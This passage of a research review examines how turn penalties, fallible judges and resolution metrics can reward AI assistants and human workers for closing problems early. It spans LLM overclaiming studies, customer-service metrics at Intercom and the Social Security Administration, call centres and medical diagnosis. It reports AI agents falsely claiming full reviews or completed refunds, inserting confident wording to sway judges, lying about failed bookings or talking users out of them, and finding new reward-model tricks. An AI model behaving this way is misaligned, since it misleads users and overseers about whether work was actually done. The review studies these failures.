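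*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. The tasks were feasible, the files fitted within every model's limits, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. An agent got credit for a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's working record. Even by this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.

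| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: left it out | Incomplete runs: claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

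(Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so its row rests on 40 runs instead of 100.)

Grok-4.6 would rank far ahead of the others if a test counted only false statements. But 62 percent of all its runs ended in a report that misled through either a false statement or an undisclosed gap, compared with 40 percent for Claude Fable 5. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the collections, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

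Developers now check their own models for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, the safety documents published with a model. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

Similar problems appear in real working sessions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from programmers' conversations with coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. Some of those claims were about technical explanations or where evidence came from, so the 37 percent does not measure how often agents falsely claimed success. In a separate set of cases, where a user challenged a claim and the agent backed down, 69 percent of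 the claims overstated success.

In one of these cases, a user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before the program needs them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code threw away every database command that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had changed the code without establishing that the change worked.

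Users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to sort out such a false report, and the agent spent nearly 13 minutes of recorded working time on it. If an episode ends with the agent's report, the reward doesn't count those turns. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, they would lower the reward by about 0.22, roughly as much as four clarifying questions. The average covers only problems that users noticed. An unnoticed false report adds no further turns, even if it causes harm later.

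Neither study reveals why the agents behave this way, since both examined finished models whose full training rewards are not public.

### Judges that respond to confident wording

Customer service offers a closer match to the router example. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated service conversations in which a program had checked whether the company's database ended in the right state. In 45 percent of the failed airline conversations and about 48 percent of the failed retail ones, the agent announced a completed action, such as a refund, that the database did not contain. These "false successes" made up about one in ten conversations overall, since most conversations succeeded.

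False success made up only 3 percent of failures in the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, as a real customer can check whether a phone has a signal. This fits the idea that a lower q allows fewer false claims, but Advani cautions that there was only one such setting and that it differed from the others in other ways too.

Advani then asked five language models to judge the conversations. Each judge was scored by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.64 under any prompt, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Among failed conversations, their failure ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were about 0.3 higher when the assistant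 admitted the failure than when it falsely claimed success.

That comparison involves different conversations, so something other than the wording could explain part of the gap. A small preliminary test by Advani came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style flipped the verdict in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. This estimate of Δ is close to the 0.2 in the example of the reassuring sentence. The judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

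In a second set of Advani's tasks, involving apps for music, shopping and the like, agents falsely claimed success in 88 percent of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70 percent on the hardest. This is consistent with the formula. The value of (1 − p)Δ is larger on hard tasks because failures are more common there, but within the failures alone, persuasion is worth Δ whatever the difficulty. The formula therefore does not predict that the percentage should rise with difficulty.

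There is also evidence that training can produce such wording. Yang and colleagues describe how Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools would return, learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. These raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. An assistant in an earlier project, SALMON, began ending its answers by claiming that they were helpful or perfect. Persuasive wording does not always work, though. In another experiment they describe, a fixed persuasive reply with no information about the task won less than 1 percent of its comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge.

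### Steering users instead of lying to them

An assistant can also raise q without making a false claim, by changing what the user wants or says. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wants to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error.

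The assistant learned to avoid mentioning that a booking had failed. It often lied that the booking had gone through, and sometimes pretended it had not yet tried and asked for more details. It also learned to cast doubt on the trip, since a user who gives up on going has no failed booking to complain about. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Williams and colleagues tried to stop this by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the assistant began talking users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. A developer who checks only for false statements could therefore replace one form of premature closure with another that is harder to detect.

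In a therapy-style chat, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to identify them and treated the others properly. If customers differ in how readily they accept a fix, an assistant could similarly learn to close cases early with the trusting ones, and its average record would still look fine. This is an extrapolation from experiments in which the users were language models with no technical problem to solve, conversations lasted at most two turns, and there was no penalty for extra turns.

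Evidence from real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a message with a heart. They tested three versions that differed only in the weight on that prediction, each on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Messages containing "bye" |
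|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +10% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model evidently learned to produce the goodbye that tends to accompany satisfaction. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their messages with a question about half as often as the untreated version. Many of those questions were probably offers such as "How can I help you further?", so the drop does not show that the model stopped asking what users needed. But a customer who is still unsure whether the router is fixed would be worse off without even that offer.

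Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model steering toward closure itself. It shows that training can teach a model to end conversations unnecessarily when reward happens to coincide with endings. But Han and colleagues did not reward speed, and most of the chats had no problem to resolve. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which rewarding an assistant for few turns taught it to steer users into closing unsolved problems. The formula predicts that this could happen, and each half of the mechanism has now been observed separately, but the size of the effect is unknown.

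### Simulated users as judges

In training, the user who accepts or rejects a fix is usually a simulator, and simulators express satisfaction in quite different ways. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulator's own rating was the reward, so any tendency to accept fixes too easily contributed directly to q. Suh and colleagues let the simulator end the conversation but used two other models, which had access to the user's goal, to score it. In the service conversations that Advani studied, the reward came from the database, so the simulated customer's satisfaction did not affect it.

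Simulated users may accept wrong answers more readily than people do, and the difference could change which behaviour training rewards. Suppose simulated users accept half of all wrong answers and real users would accept a fifth. With the values in the first table, training in simulation favours answering at once by 0.025, whereas the same reward with real users would favour asking by 0.02. Suh and colleagues did not measure acceptance of wrong answers, but they found that assistants scored higher with the role-playing simulator. The same untrained assistant scored 68.5 out of 100 with it and 60.9 with the simulator trained on real users' messages. The judges and their instructions were identical, so the simulators' behaviour accounts for the gap. The role-playing simulator may have accepted wrong answers more readily, but making clearer requests would also have raised the assistant's score.

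The gains from training shrank as the test users became more realistic. An assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved by 20 points when tested with that simulator and by 12 points with the learned one. With real people, it had no measurable advantage over the untrained assistant and lost to the assistant trained with the learned simulator 57 percent of the time.

On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants did somewhat better after training with role-play simulators that had extra instructions such as "Be Impatient", but still not as well as after training with the learned simulator. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant gain, which suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily play a customer more realistically.

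The human test could not have shown whether people leave early with a plausible but wrong fix. Participants were writing blog posts, stories and personal statements, and they had to continue for at least five turns, choosing the better of two replies in each.

### When a customer agrees but the complaint is badly handled

The complaint scenarios by Ng and colleagues measure acceptance and quality separately, which shows how far the two can differ. A simulated customer either agrees to a resolution or breaks off the conversation, and a judge then rates how fairly the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how suitable the outcome was. In one comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the much smaller Qwen3-8B both won agreement in 79 percent of cases, but their quality ratings were 3.47 and 2.95 out of 5.

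Agreement isn't worthless as a signal. GPT-5 had both high agreement and high quality in all five industries, and GPT-4o mini did poorly on both. The trouble is that agents can also obtain agreement by other means. Ng and colleagues recorded when each agent first offered compensation and how much of the customer's story had come out by then:

| Model | First offer made in turn 1 | Share of the story known at the first offer |
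|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 26% |

(The last column averages over offers made in any turn.)

They describe early compensation as "an easy route to complaint closure". In the stopping rule, the offer raises q because the customer becomes more willing to accept a resolution that the agent has not properly worked out. Unless the reward penalizes compensation, as Gao and colleagues did with vouchers, the agent loses no reward by persuading customers this way. Early offers don't always work, however. GPT-4o mini usually offered money at once and still had among the lowest agreement rates.

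Training can improve agreement and quality together. Ng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on well-handled conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies chosen to target the agents' known weaknesses. Agreement rose from 79 to 96 percent and quality from 2.95 to 3.58, while compensation fell by almost half. They did not test whether training on agreement alone would lower quality. GPT-5, itself one of the tested models, rated quality from the conversation, so even that rating does not show whether the lost suitcase was found. Live support has the same gap when a company counts a customer's silence as a resolution.

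### Longer training conversations did not prevent gaming

Training over several turns does not necessarily stop an assistant from earning reward with empty tricks, even though its earlier messages affect the rest of the conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tested this with its counselling assistant. In the single-reply version, the reward model's score kept rising while an outside measure of counselling quality peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. In the multi-turn version, the assistant wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received the average of the reward model's scores for them. The outside measure again improved at first and then declined, while the reward model's score kept rising.

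The extra turns made the conversation longer, but the reward model still scored each reply on how it looked at that point, with no information about whether the patient was better off. Some of the tricks also stayed the same, such as asking several questions in one message. These tricks involve asking too much rather than too little, but the same formula applies. A question that doesn't change the chance of helping can still raise the judge's approval by Δ, and it then earns (1 − p)Δ even though the answer is useless. A flawed judge encourages the assistant to end conversations too early or ask needless questions, depending on which it overrates. A penalty for each turn would strengthen the incentive to end early.

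Correcting the reward model's known mistakes did not solve the problem either. The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs of replies that contrasted good counselling with the tricks the assistant had used, added them to the reward model's training data, and started again. The assistant found new tricks, mostly different from the first set, and the outside measure again rose and then fell. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on ordinary test pairs, at just under 79 percent, so this accuracy did not predict how either model would perform once an assistant had trained against it.

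## What have speed and resolution targets done in customer service?

Call centres measured their staff by speed long before anyone trained an assistant with a penalty for each turn. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) covers every call that a small Israeli bank's call centre received in 1999. From January to October, 7 percent of customers' conversations with staff lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 2 percent in November and December. The centre's manager had discovered that most of these very short calls came from workers who hung up on customers to get extra rest, and the bank acted in October to stop it.

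About 450,000 callers asked for a person that year, and staff served about 80 percent of them, or roughly 30,000 a month. If 2 percent is the normal share of very short calls, workers were cutting off about 1,500 customers a month. Other things changed at the centre that year, but the manager's discovery explains the drop directly.

Brown and colleagues add that hanging up on customers is not uncommon elsewhere, often because incentive schemes put too much weight on short calls or the number of calls handled. They do not show that this bank had such a scheme. The case is good evidence that workers will end calls early when they benefit from doing so, but only weak evidence about speed targets.

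Average call length can be badly misleading. Suppose an ordinary call lasts three minutes and workers cut off 5 percent of callers after five seconds. The average call becomes almost 5 percent shorter, which looks like an improvement. Customers who call back also increase the number of calls handled. Brown and colleagues noticed the problem because they looked at the whole distribution of call lengths, where the ten-second calls stood out.

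Service can also get worse when staff aren't trying to work less. In *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, Oliva and Sterman (2001) propose that the nature of services, combined with common management practices, pushes providers toward giving less service and can lock industries into a cycle of falling standards. They name three features of services. Staff produce the service while the customer is there, so a firm cannot stockpile it for busy days. Quality is hard to measure, and capacity depends mostly on how many people are working.

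A call centre could enter such a cycle after one busy month. Staff shorten their calls to clear the queue, and the average handle time falls. Managers then plan next year's staffing around the shorter time, which leaves the centre with too few people to return to longer calls. Managers can see the saving in the accounts but can easily miss the loss of quality.

Oliva and Sterman built a formal model of service delivery and fitted it using statistical estimates, interviews, observations and archival records. Their account therefore has empirical support, but a fitted model is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that gives only some workers a speed target.

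### A case where faster service stayed good

Faster service is not necessarily worse. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business software company who answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. The company gradually gave some of them a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Because people on the same team got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it.

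| Measure | Average before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time per chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | −0.12 (negligible) |
| Chats resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |

The last row shows the study's main result, a 15 percent rise in productivity. That figure alone is little evidence about quality, because at the new pace of about 2.8 chats an hour, the share of chats resolved could have dropped from 82 to about 71 percent before the number resolved per hour fell below its old level. The result is reassuring because the researchers also measured the resolution rate and satisfaction separately, and neither fell noticeably.

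The effects varied with workers' skill. Less skilled workers became faster and better, and resolved 30 percent more issues per hour. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations declined a little. They also followed the tool's suggestions more closely over time, even though this made their work slightly worse.

The company offered workers bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour or resolution rate, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay. But workers had these incentives with or without the tool, so the study measures the effect of better suggestions, not of speed targets. The main outcomes also do not include whether customers contacted the company again, so a fix that failed the next day could still count as a resolution.

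The tool's developers trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker resolved the issue and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, top performers often ask more questions before they offer a solution, because diagnosing the problem first keeps them from wasting time on the wrong one later.

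Speed and careful questioning could go together here because, if the first fix failed while the customer was still in the chat, the worker had to try again, which increased the handle time. A session lasted about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding the cause. The router customer's connection, by contrast, fails again only in the evening, after the chat has ended, so a handle-time label would favour the worker who skipped the question about the weather.

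The tool also learned that phrases like "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" were associated with good outcomes. Such phrases may calm worried customers, or good workers may use them more often. In either case, the phrase is not evidence of whether the fix works.

### What counts as a resolution

When an automated system answers first, companies often track containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a human worker. Containment is easy to measure and closely tied to cost. At the Israeli bank, about 750,000 of 1.2 million calls ended in the automated telephone system. Many of those callers probably wanted an account balance and got it. But callers who give up on the menu and hang up also count as contained.

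Intercom, which sells customer-service software, divides the resolutions of its AI agent, Fin, into confirmed and assumed. (The company renamed itself Fin in May 2026, as BTW Media's *Intercom's AI support test is the resolution customers accept* reports, but this report uses the old name to distinguish the company from the agent.) Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines a confirmed resolution as one where the customer responds positively to the agent's last answer, for example by writing "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after the last answer without responding negatively or asking for a person. Fin's resolution rate includes both kinds.

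Intercom's nearest measure to containment is deflection, which also includes customers who left unhappy:

| How the conversation ends | Resolution | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Customer writes that the answer helped | Confirmed | Yes |
| Customer leaves silently after an answer | Assumed | Yes |
| Customer leaves after a negative response | No | Yes |
| Customer leaves before getting an answer | No | Yes |
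| Customer asks for a person | No | No |

A company that aimed only for deflection would score as well on that measure by annoying customers as by helping them. The resolution rate avoids the most obvious failures, but it still counts customers who stop replying as successes.

These definitions also put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. A conversation counts as an assumed resolution if the customer stops replying after Fin gives an answer, but it is "pending" and does not count if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a question.

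Suppose 100 customers contact an agent with a problem. If the agent answers at once, it solves the problem for 80 of them. If it asks a question first, 10 customers never reply, and it solves the problem for 95 percent of the rest. Half of the customers who receive a wrong answer leave without complaint and are counted as resolved. Answering at once therefore solves 80 problems and records 90 resolutions, while asking first solves about 86 and records about 88. Asking first solves more problems but gets the lower score, even though the score does not penalize extra turns. The size of this effect in practice depends on how many customers abandon the conversation when asked a question, and those numbers are not public.

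Intercom charges businesses 99 cents for each resolution by its assistant, Fin, as Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains, and a user's silence counts as an assumed resolution. Intercom says that its revenue was tied directly to Fin's performance and that this aligns its incentives with those of its customers. Charging per resolution does align them better than charging per message would, but those customers are the businesses, not the people who come to Fin for help.

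Even a confirmed resolution depends on how the customer's words are interpreted. In one of Intercom's examples, Fin explains that only a human can unlock a bank card, offers to connect the customer with a person, and asks whether that was what they were looking for. The customer replies that they need to unlock the card and adds "Yes please". Fin's language-model classifier classifies this request for a person as praise for the answer. Intercom warns that such a mistake could make Fin "abandon the user prematurely" and charge the business for a failed resolution.

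To check its classifiers, Intercom had Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 customer replies and compared its labels with theirs. Claude disagreed with about 14 percent of the existing classifier's positive labels. The classifier also missed about 23 percent of the replies that Claude labeled negative. A smaller model Intercom had trained as a replacement disagreed with Claude at almost the same rates, although it handled the card example correctly. Claude can be wrong too, so these are not exact error rates, but they suggest that "confirmed" should not be taken literally.

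Intercom's reports also include recontact within 24, 48 and 72 hours. The measure counts any new conversation by the same customer after a resolution, whatever the topic, so some of the returns it counts don't indicate failure. The rate is also a share of all conversations rather than resolved ones. If 50 of 1,000 conversations follow a recent resolution and Fin resolved 600, the reported rate is 5 percent, but 50 returns for 600 resolutions is about 8 percent. Still, the 48-hour version would count the router customer who writes again the next evening, a return that neither kind of resolution would reflect.

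### Training on a prediction of success

Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, described the company's training in a 2026 interview with the podcast Chain of Thought. Intercom built a model that predicts whether an answer has resolved the customer's question, as a stand-in for the signal from real customers. The reward in reinforcement learning depends partly on this prediction and partly on other inputs, such as the answer's length and use of bullet points. Language models act as additional judges. The training uses recorded material rather than live conversations.

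This is a commercial example of the fallible judge in the earlier formula. The answers it rewards depend on which signal the model learned to predict. An answer that makes customers give up would score well if the model learned to predict customers' silence. If it learned to predict thanks, the answer would have to please customers, but a fix that fails later could still do that.

Intercom's main safeguard is a live comparison after training. Reid says the company tests every new model against the old one in real conversations and checks that assumed resolutions have risen and confirmed resolutions have not fallen. The ratio between the two should stay roughly constant. The aim is to avoid building what Reid calls "a deflection machine". When Intercom moved Fin from GPT to Claude Sonnet, the comparison covered several million interactions, enough to detect quite small changes.

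Reid puts confirmed resolutions at about 30 to 40 percent of the number of assumed ones, which would make them roughly a quarter of the total. So about three quarters of the resolutions Intercom charges for are assumed from the customer's silence. Many of those customers surely got what they needed and saw no reason to say so, but nobody can tell from their silence how many did.

The published results of this training are good by Intercom's measures. In March 2026 the company introduced Apex 1.0, an answering model trained by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. VentureBeat reported a resolution rate of 73.1 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. One large gaming customer's rate rose from 68 to 75 percent, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. VentureBeat describes the rate as the share of issues "fully resolved without human intervention",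 but Intercom's definitions also count everyone who left without asking for more help. A higher rate could therefore mean either that the assistant is better or that customers abandon it more readily.

The figures for the later models are more informative because they cover confirmed resolutions. Fin's product page reports that Apex 2.0 gets 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, with 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations (invented statements), and that a related model for multi-step tasks gets 15 percent more than Claude Sonnet 5. The page also lists, as a feature of Apex 2.0, asking for clarification instead of guessing.

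These are relative increases on a fairly small base. If about 67 percent of conversations count as resolved (Fin's average in early 2026) and customers confirm a quarter of those, an 8.6 percent increase adds one or two confirmed resolutions per hundred conversations, which is still worthwhile for a service of this size. Together with the drop in hallucinations, this is decent evidence that training on predicted resolution did not simply teach the model to drive people away. The page gives no recontact figures, so it is unclear whether more fixes lasted.

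### Slower replies, more resolutions

An experiment Intercom ran in late 2024 shows how its measures can change when the answers do not. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes how the company randomly delayed replies from its assistant, Fin, in a tenth of conversations. The delay was 5 seconds in 4 percent of all conversations, 10 seconds in 3 percent, 15 seconds in 2 percent and 20 seconds in 1 percent. Reply times already varied by this much, so customers were unlikely to notice anything odd.

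The researchers expected slower replies to make more customers leave. That would raise assumed resolutions and lower confirmed ones, since irritated customers are less likely to say thanks. The overall resolution rate did rise, by up to 2 percentage points, mostly because of assumed resolutions. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points at the longer delays. Negative responses did not increase and may have fallen. Satisfaction ratings showed no clear change, although more customers answered the survey.

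The team first suspected a data error, so it checked the records and ran two more experiments. One delayed the replies of Intercom's older and much faster bot, which used no language model. The other added time back to a new version of Fin that happened to be two seconds faster. Both gave similar results, so a simple error or chance is an unlikely explanation.

Tabacof prefers a psychological explanation. Customers who wait longer may think the reply took more effort or came from something more human, and so rate it more highly. Some customers had complained that Fin's emails arrived suspiciously fast. This explanation is plausible, but one piece of the supporting evidence counts partly against it. When Intercom showed customers detailed messages about what Fin was doing while it worked, confirmed resolutions fell slightly. If visible effort makes people value an answer more, those messages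 should have helped. The result fits better with the idea that customers like a reply that seems human.

People leaving early can explain the extra assumed resolutions and perhaps the drop in negative responses, because a customer who has gone cannot complain. It could also explain the extra thanks, though less obviously, because a confirmed resolution depends on the customer's response to the last answer. Suppose a customer says that the first answer helped, then asks something else, which Fin gets wrong. The conversation ends without a confirmed resolution. If slow replies discourage customers from asking that second question, more conversations will end after the thanks and count as confirmed resolutions.

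Delay might also improve Fin's answers. Fin can receive several messages from a customer before it replies, and a pause gives the customer time to add a missing detail. This would help only if the pause came before Fin had finalized its answer.

The experiment does not separate these explanations. Counting the questions per conversation would test whether customers stopped asking, and having experts grade the answers without knowing the delay would test whether the answers improved. Tracking whether customers contacted support again would help with both. Without these checks, the rise in positive feedback does not prove that customers were better served.

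The result also exposes a weakness in Intercom's check on new models, which would pass a change that only made Fin slower. If 50 resolutions per hundred conversations are assumed and 17 are confirmed, the ratio of confirmed to assumed resolutions is 34 percent. If a delay adds 1.6 assumed and 0.4 confirmed resolutions, both counts rise and the ratio barely changes, to 33.7 percent.

Intercom recognised part of this problem. When a new version is faster than the old one, Tabacof recommends adding a third test group that gets the new version with a delay to match the old one's speed. Reid told Chain of Thought that a longer answer can seem better just because it takes longer to arrive. Any live test of a length penalty should include the same correction, since shorter replies arrive sooner and could get fewer thanks for that reason alone.

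The experiment tested speed in seconds rather than turns, so it does not directly show the effect of a per-turn penalty. It does show that training an assistant only on Intercom's resolution measures would slightly reward slow replies. Intercom still made Fin faster, because it believed that businesses wanted a good experience for their users even if the measures did not require it. By March 2025 the typical wait before a reply began was 7 seconds, 60 percent less than at its peak.

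### The callers a survey leaves out

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, has also expanded its use of automation. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by its Office of the Inspector General, reports that the agency's automated telephone service handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before. Part of the increase came from a chatbot that answers 74 common questions.

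The auditors concluded that the agency's published figures were accurate and that its service had improved. An average of 87 percent of callers who answered a post-call survey said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. But the agency offered the survey only to people who had spoken to an employee. Callers served only by automation could leave feedback on the agency's website, which collects comments on all kinds of contact together.

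The missing group is about half of everyone served. Of the 68 million callers the agency counted as served that year, employees spoke to about 33 million, either directly or by calling them back. If automation resolved only half of its calls, the rate for all callers would be about 68 percent, even if the 87 percent is right for those who spoke to employees. There is no evidence that automation did so badly, but the survey doesn't rule it out, because the 87 percent doesn't include automated calls.

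The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The auditors did not check the numbers for 2024, and until April 2025 the agency counted the automated system's responses rather than calls, so one call could count several times. But the counting method probably doesn't explain all of an increase this large.

The agency's main measure of speed had its own omission. Callers facing a wait of more than five minutes could ask for a callback, and the agency then recorded their waiting time as zero:

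| Average wait | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Callers who stayed on the line | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Callers waiting for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

All three waits fell, so the improvement was real. But the 7-minute figure for September averages the waits of people on hold with a large number of waits counted as zero, so it was not a typical wait for anyone. Automation was also not the only cause, since in July the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the national line.

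About 25 million calls that year ended without any service. Some callers hung up, some got a busy message, and others missed their callback or never got one because the agency cancelled unfinished requests at the end of each day. The waiting times exclude these calls, so cancelling a request did not raise the average callback time, while answering that caller after four hours would have. The auditors do not suggest that the agency cancelled requests for this reason, but training an assistant to lower such an average would reward it for cancelling them.

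### From call centres to trained assistants

The bank's workers hung up because they were tired. A language model does not tire, so it gains nothing by ending a conversation unless its training rewarded that. The bank's 7 percent therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a trained assistant would close a conversation too soon. The incentive schemes that Brown and colleagues mention are a closer parallel. A bonus for short calls and a penalty for each turn both favour ending a conversation early if the person or program scoring it does not notice that the problem is unsolved.

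Human workers also have reasons to resist a bad target. They may feel sorry for the customer or ashamed of hanging up, and a colleague may have to deal with the angry caller who rings back. A training reward includes none of these reasons unless a designer adds them. An assistant trained on human conversations may learn some of these scruples, but further training can weaken them.

Assistants can pick up some habits directly from human agents. The tool in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues learned from workers whose pay depended partly on speed and from labels that included handling time. Its developers favoured top performers, who tended to ask more questions. A company that trained on its fastest chats instead could teach an assistant the shortcuts of hurried staff, even if the reward included no penalty for extra turns.

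The pressure of a long queue mostly disappears, because a company can run more copies of a model when demand rises. But each reply still costs money. A vendor that earns 99 cents per resolution and pays for computing on every turn makes a profit of

0.99 × resolutions − cost per turn × turns.

This has the same form as a reward with a penalty for each turn. Computing one support reply probably costs little compared with 99 cents, so the commercial pressure to save turns is weak. The pressure to have a conversation count as resolved is much stronger.

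A small rise in the error rate affects more people when a system operates at a larger scale. At the bank, each worker decided call by call whether to hang up, and at most 13 regular staff were on duty at once. A new version of an assistant changes every conversation from the day it goes live. Fin was handling more than two million conversations a week in March 2026, according to VentureBeat, so a rise of one percentage point in false closures would affect about 20,000 people a week.

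The bank could find its problem by looking for calls of under ten seconds. That search would miss an assistant that recommends a restart, asks whether it worked and says goodbye, because the conversation is of ordinary length and often ends with a thank-you.

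## Does time pressure make clinicians settle on a diagnosis too soon?

Hospitals sometimes learn the true diagnosis from a later test or an autopsy, whereas support companies rarely learn whether a fix lasted. Researchers can therefore check whether a doctor who stopped looking had the right diagnosis.

*The Influence of Time Pressure on Diagnostic Accuracy among Medical Residents* (ALQahtani, 2021) describes the usual account of diagnosis, citing the book *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978). In this account, a doctor thinks of a few possible diagnoses soon after meeting a patient, based on little evidence, and then gathers information to test them. Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before that testing is finished.

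### How often reviews of errors find premature closure

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of them involved injury, including 33 deaths. The most common cause was premature closure, which they define as "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

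Most of the errors had several causes. Graber and colleagues counted almost six contributing factors per case, and their figures imply that 46 cases combined mistakes in thinking with faults in the system, such as poor communication. Premature closure was often one of several causes, so the count does not show how many patients would have been diagnosed correctly if the doctor had kept looking.

Reviewers also know how each case ended. AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, warns of hindsight bias, which makes the right answer look more obvious than it was at the time, and of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. A reviewer who knows that the patient had a torn aorta will probably think any doctor should have considered one.

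Studying only errors also leaves out the cases in which stopping early worked. Suppose a doctor stops at the first diagnosis that fits and diagnoses 980 of 1,000 patients correctly. Reviewers who study the 20 errors will find premature closure in all of them, but they won't see the 980 patients who were spared further tests. Whether the doctor stopped too soon depends on how many of the 20 errors further tests would have caught, and on how much of a burden those tests would have been for all 1,000 patients.

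Premature closure can look less common when researchers observe the diagnosis as it happens. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of medical students working on written cases. The students made errors at a rate of 43 percent, mainly because of weak skills and knowledge, and the researchers noted premature closure in only 10 percent. The two results don't conflict, since students know less than the doctors in the 2005 review, but they show how much the ranking of causes depends on whose errors are counted and how.

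### Hurrying doctors on purpose

Experiments avoid the hindsight problem because the researchers fix the right answer in advance and randomly choose which doctors to hurry. ALQahtani's thesis reports three such experiments with residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) at hospitals in Riyadh. Each resident diagnosed eight written cases on a computer. Experts scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong, without knowing which residents had been hurried.

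The hurried residents could actually take as long as they liked, but after each case they saw one bar for the work remaining and another for the time remaining, which always suggested that they were behind. In the two later experiments, they also read messages such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule".

| Residents in the experiment | Seconds per case: hurried | Seconds per case: unhurried | Accuracy: hurried | Accuracy: unhurried |
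|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 144 | 156 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 42 | 96 | 152 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 75 | 86 | 182 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

(The first row averages four straightforward and four complex cases.)

The experiment with 37 residents can't show that hurrying is harmless, because the bars alone did not make anyone work measurably faster. The messages did make residents work faster, and in the experiment with 42 residents (ALQahtani, Rotgans and colleagues, 2016, *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*), the hurried group made 37 percent more errors.

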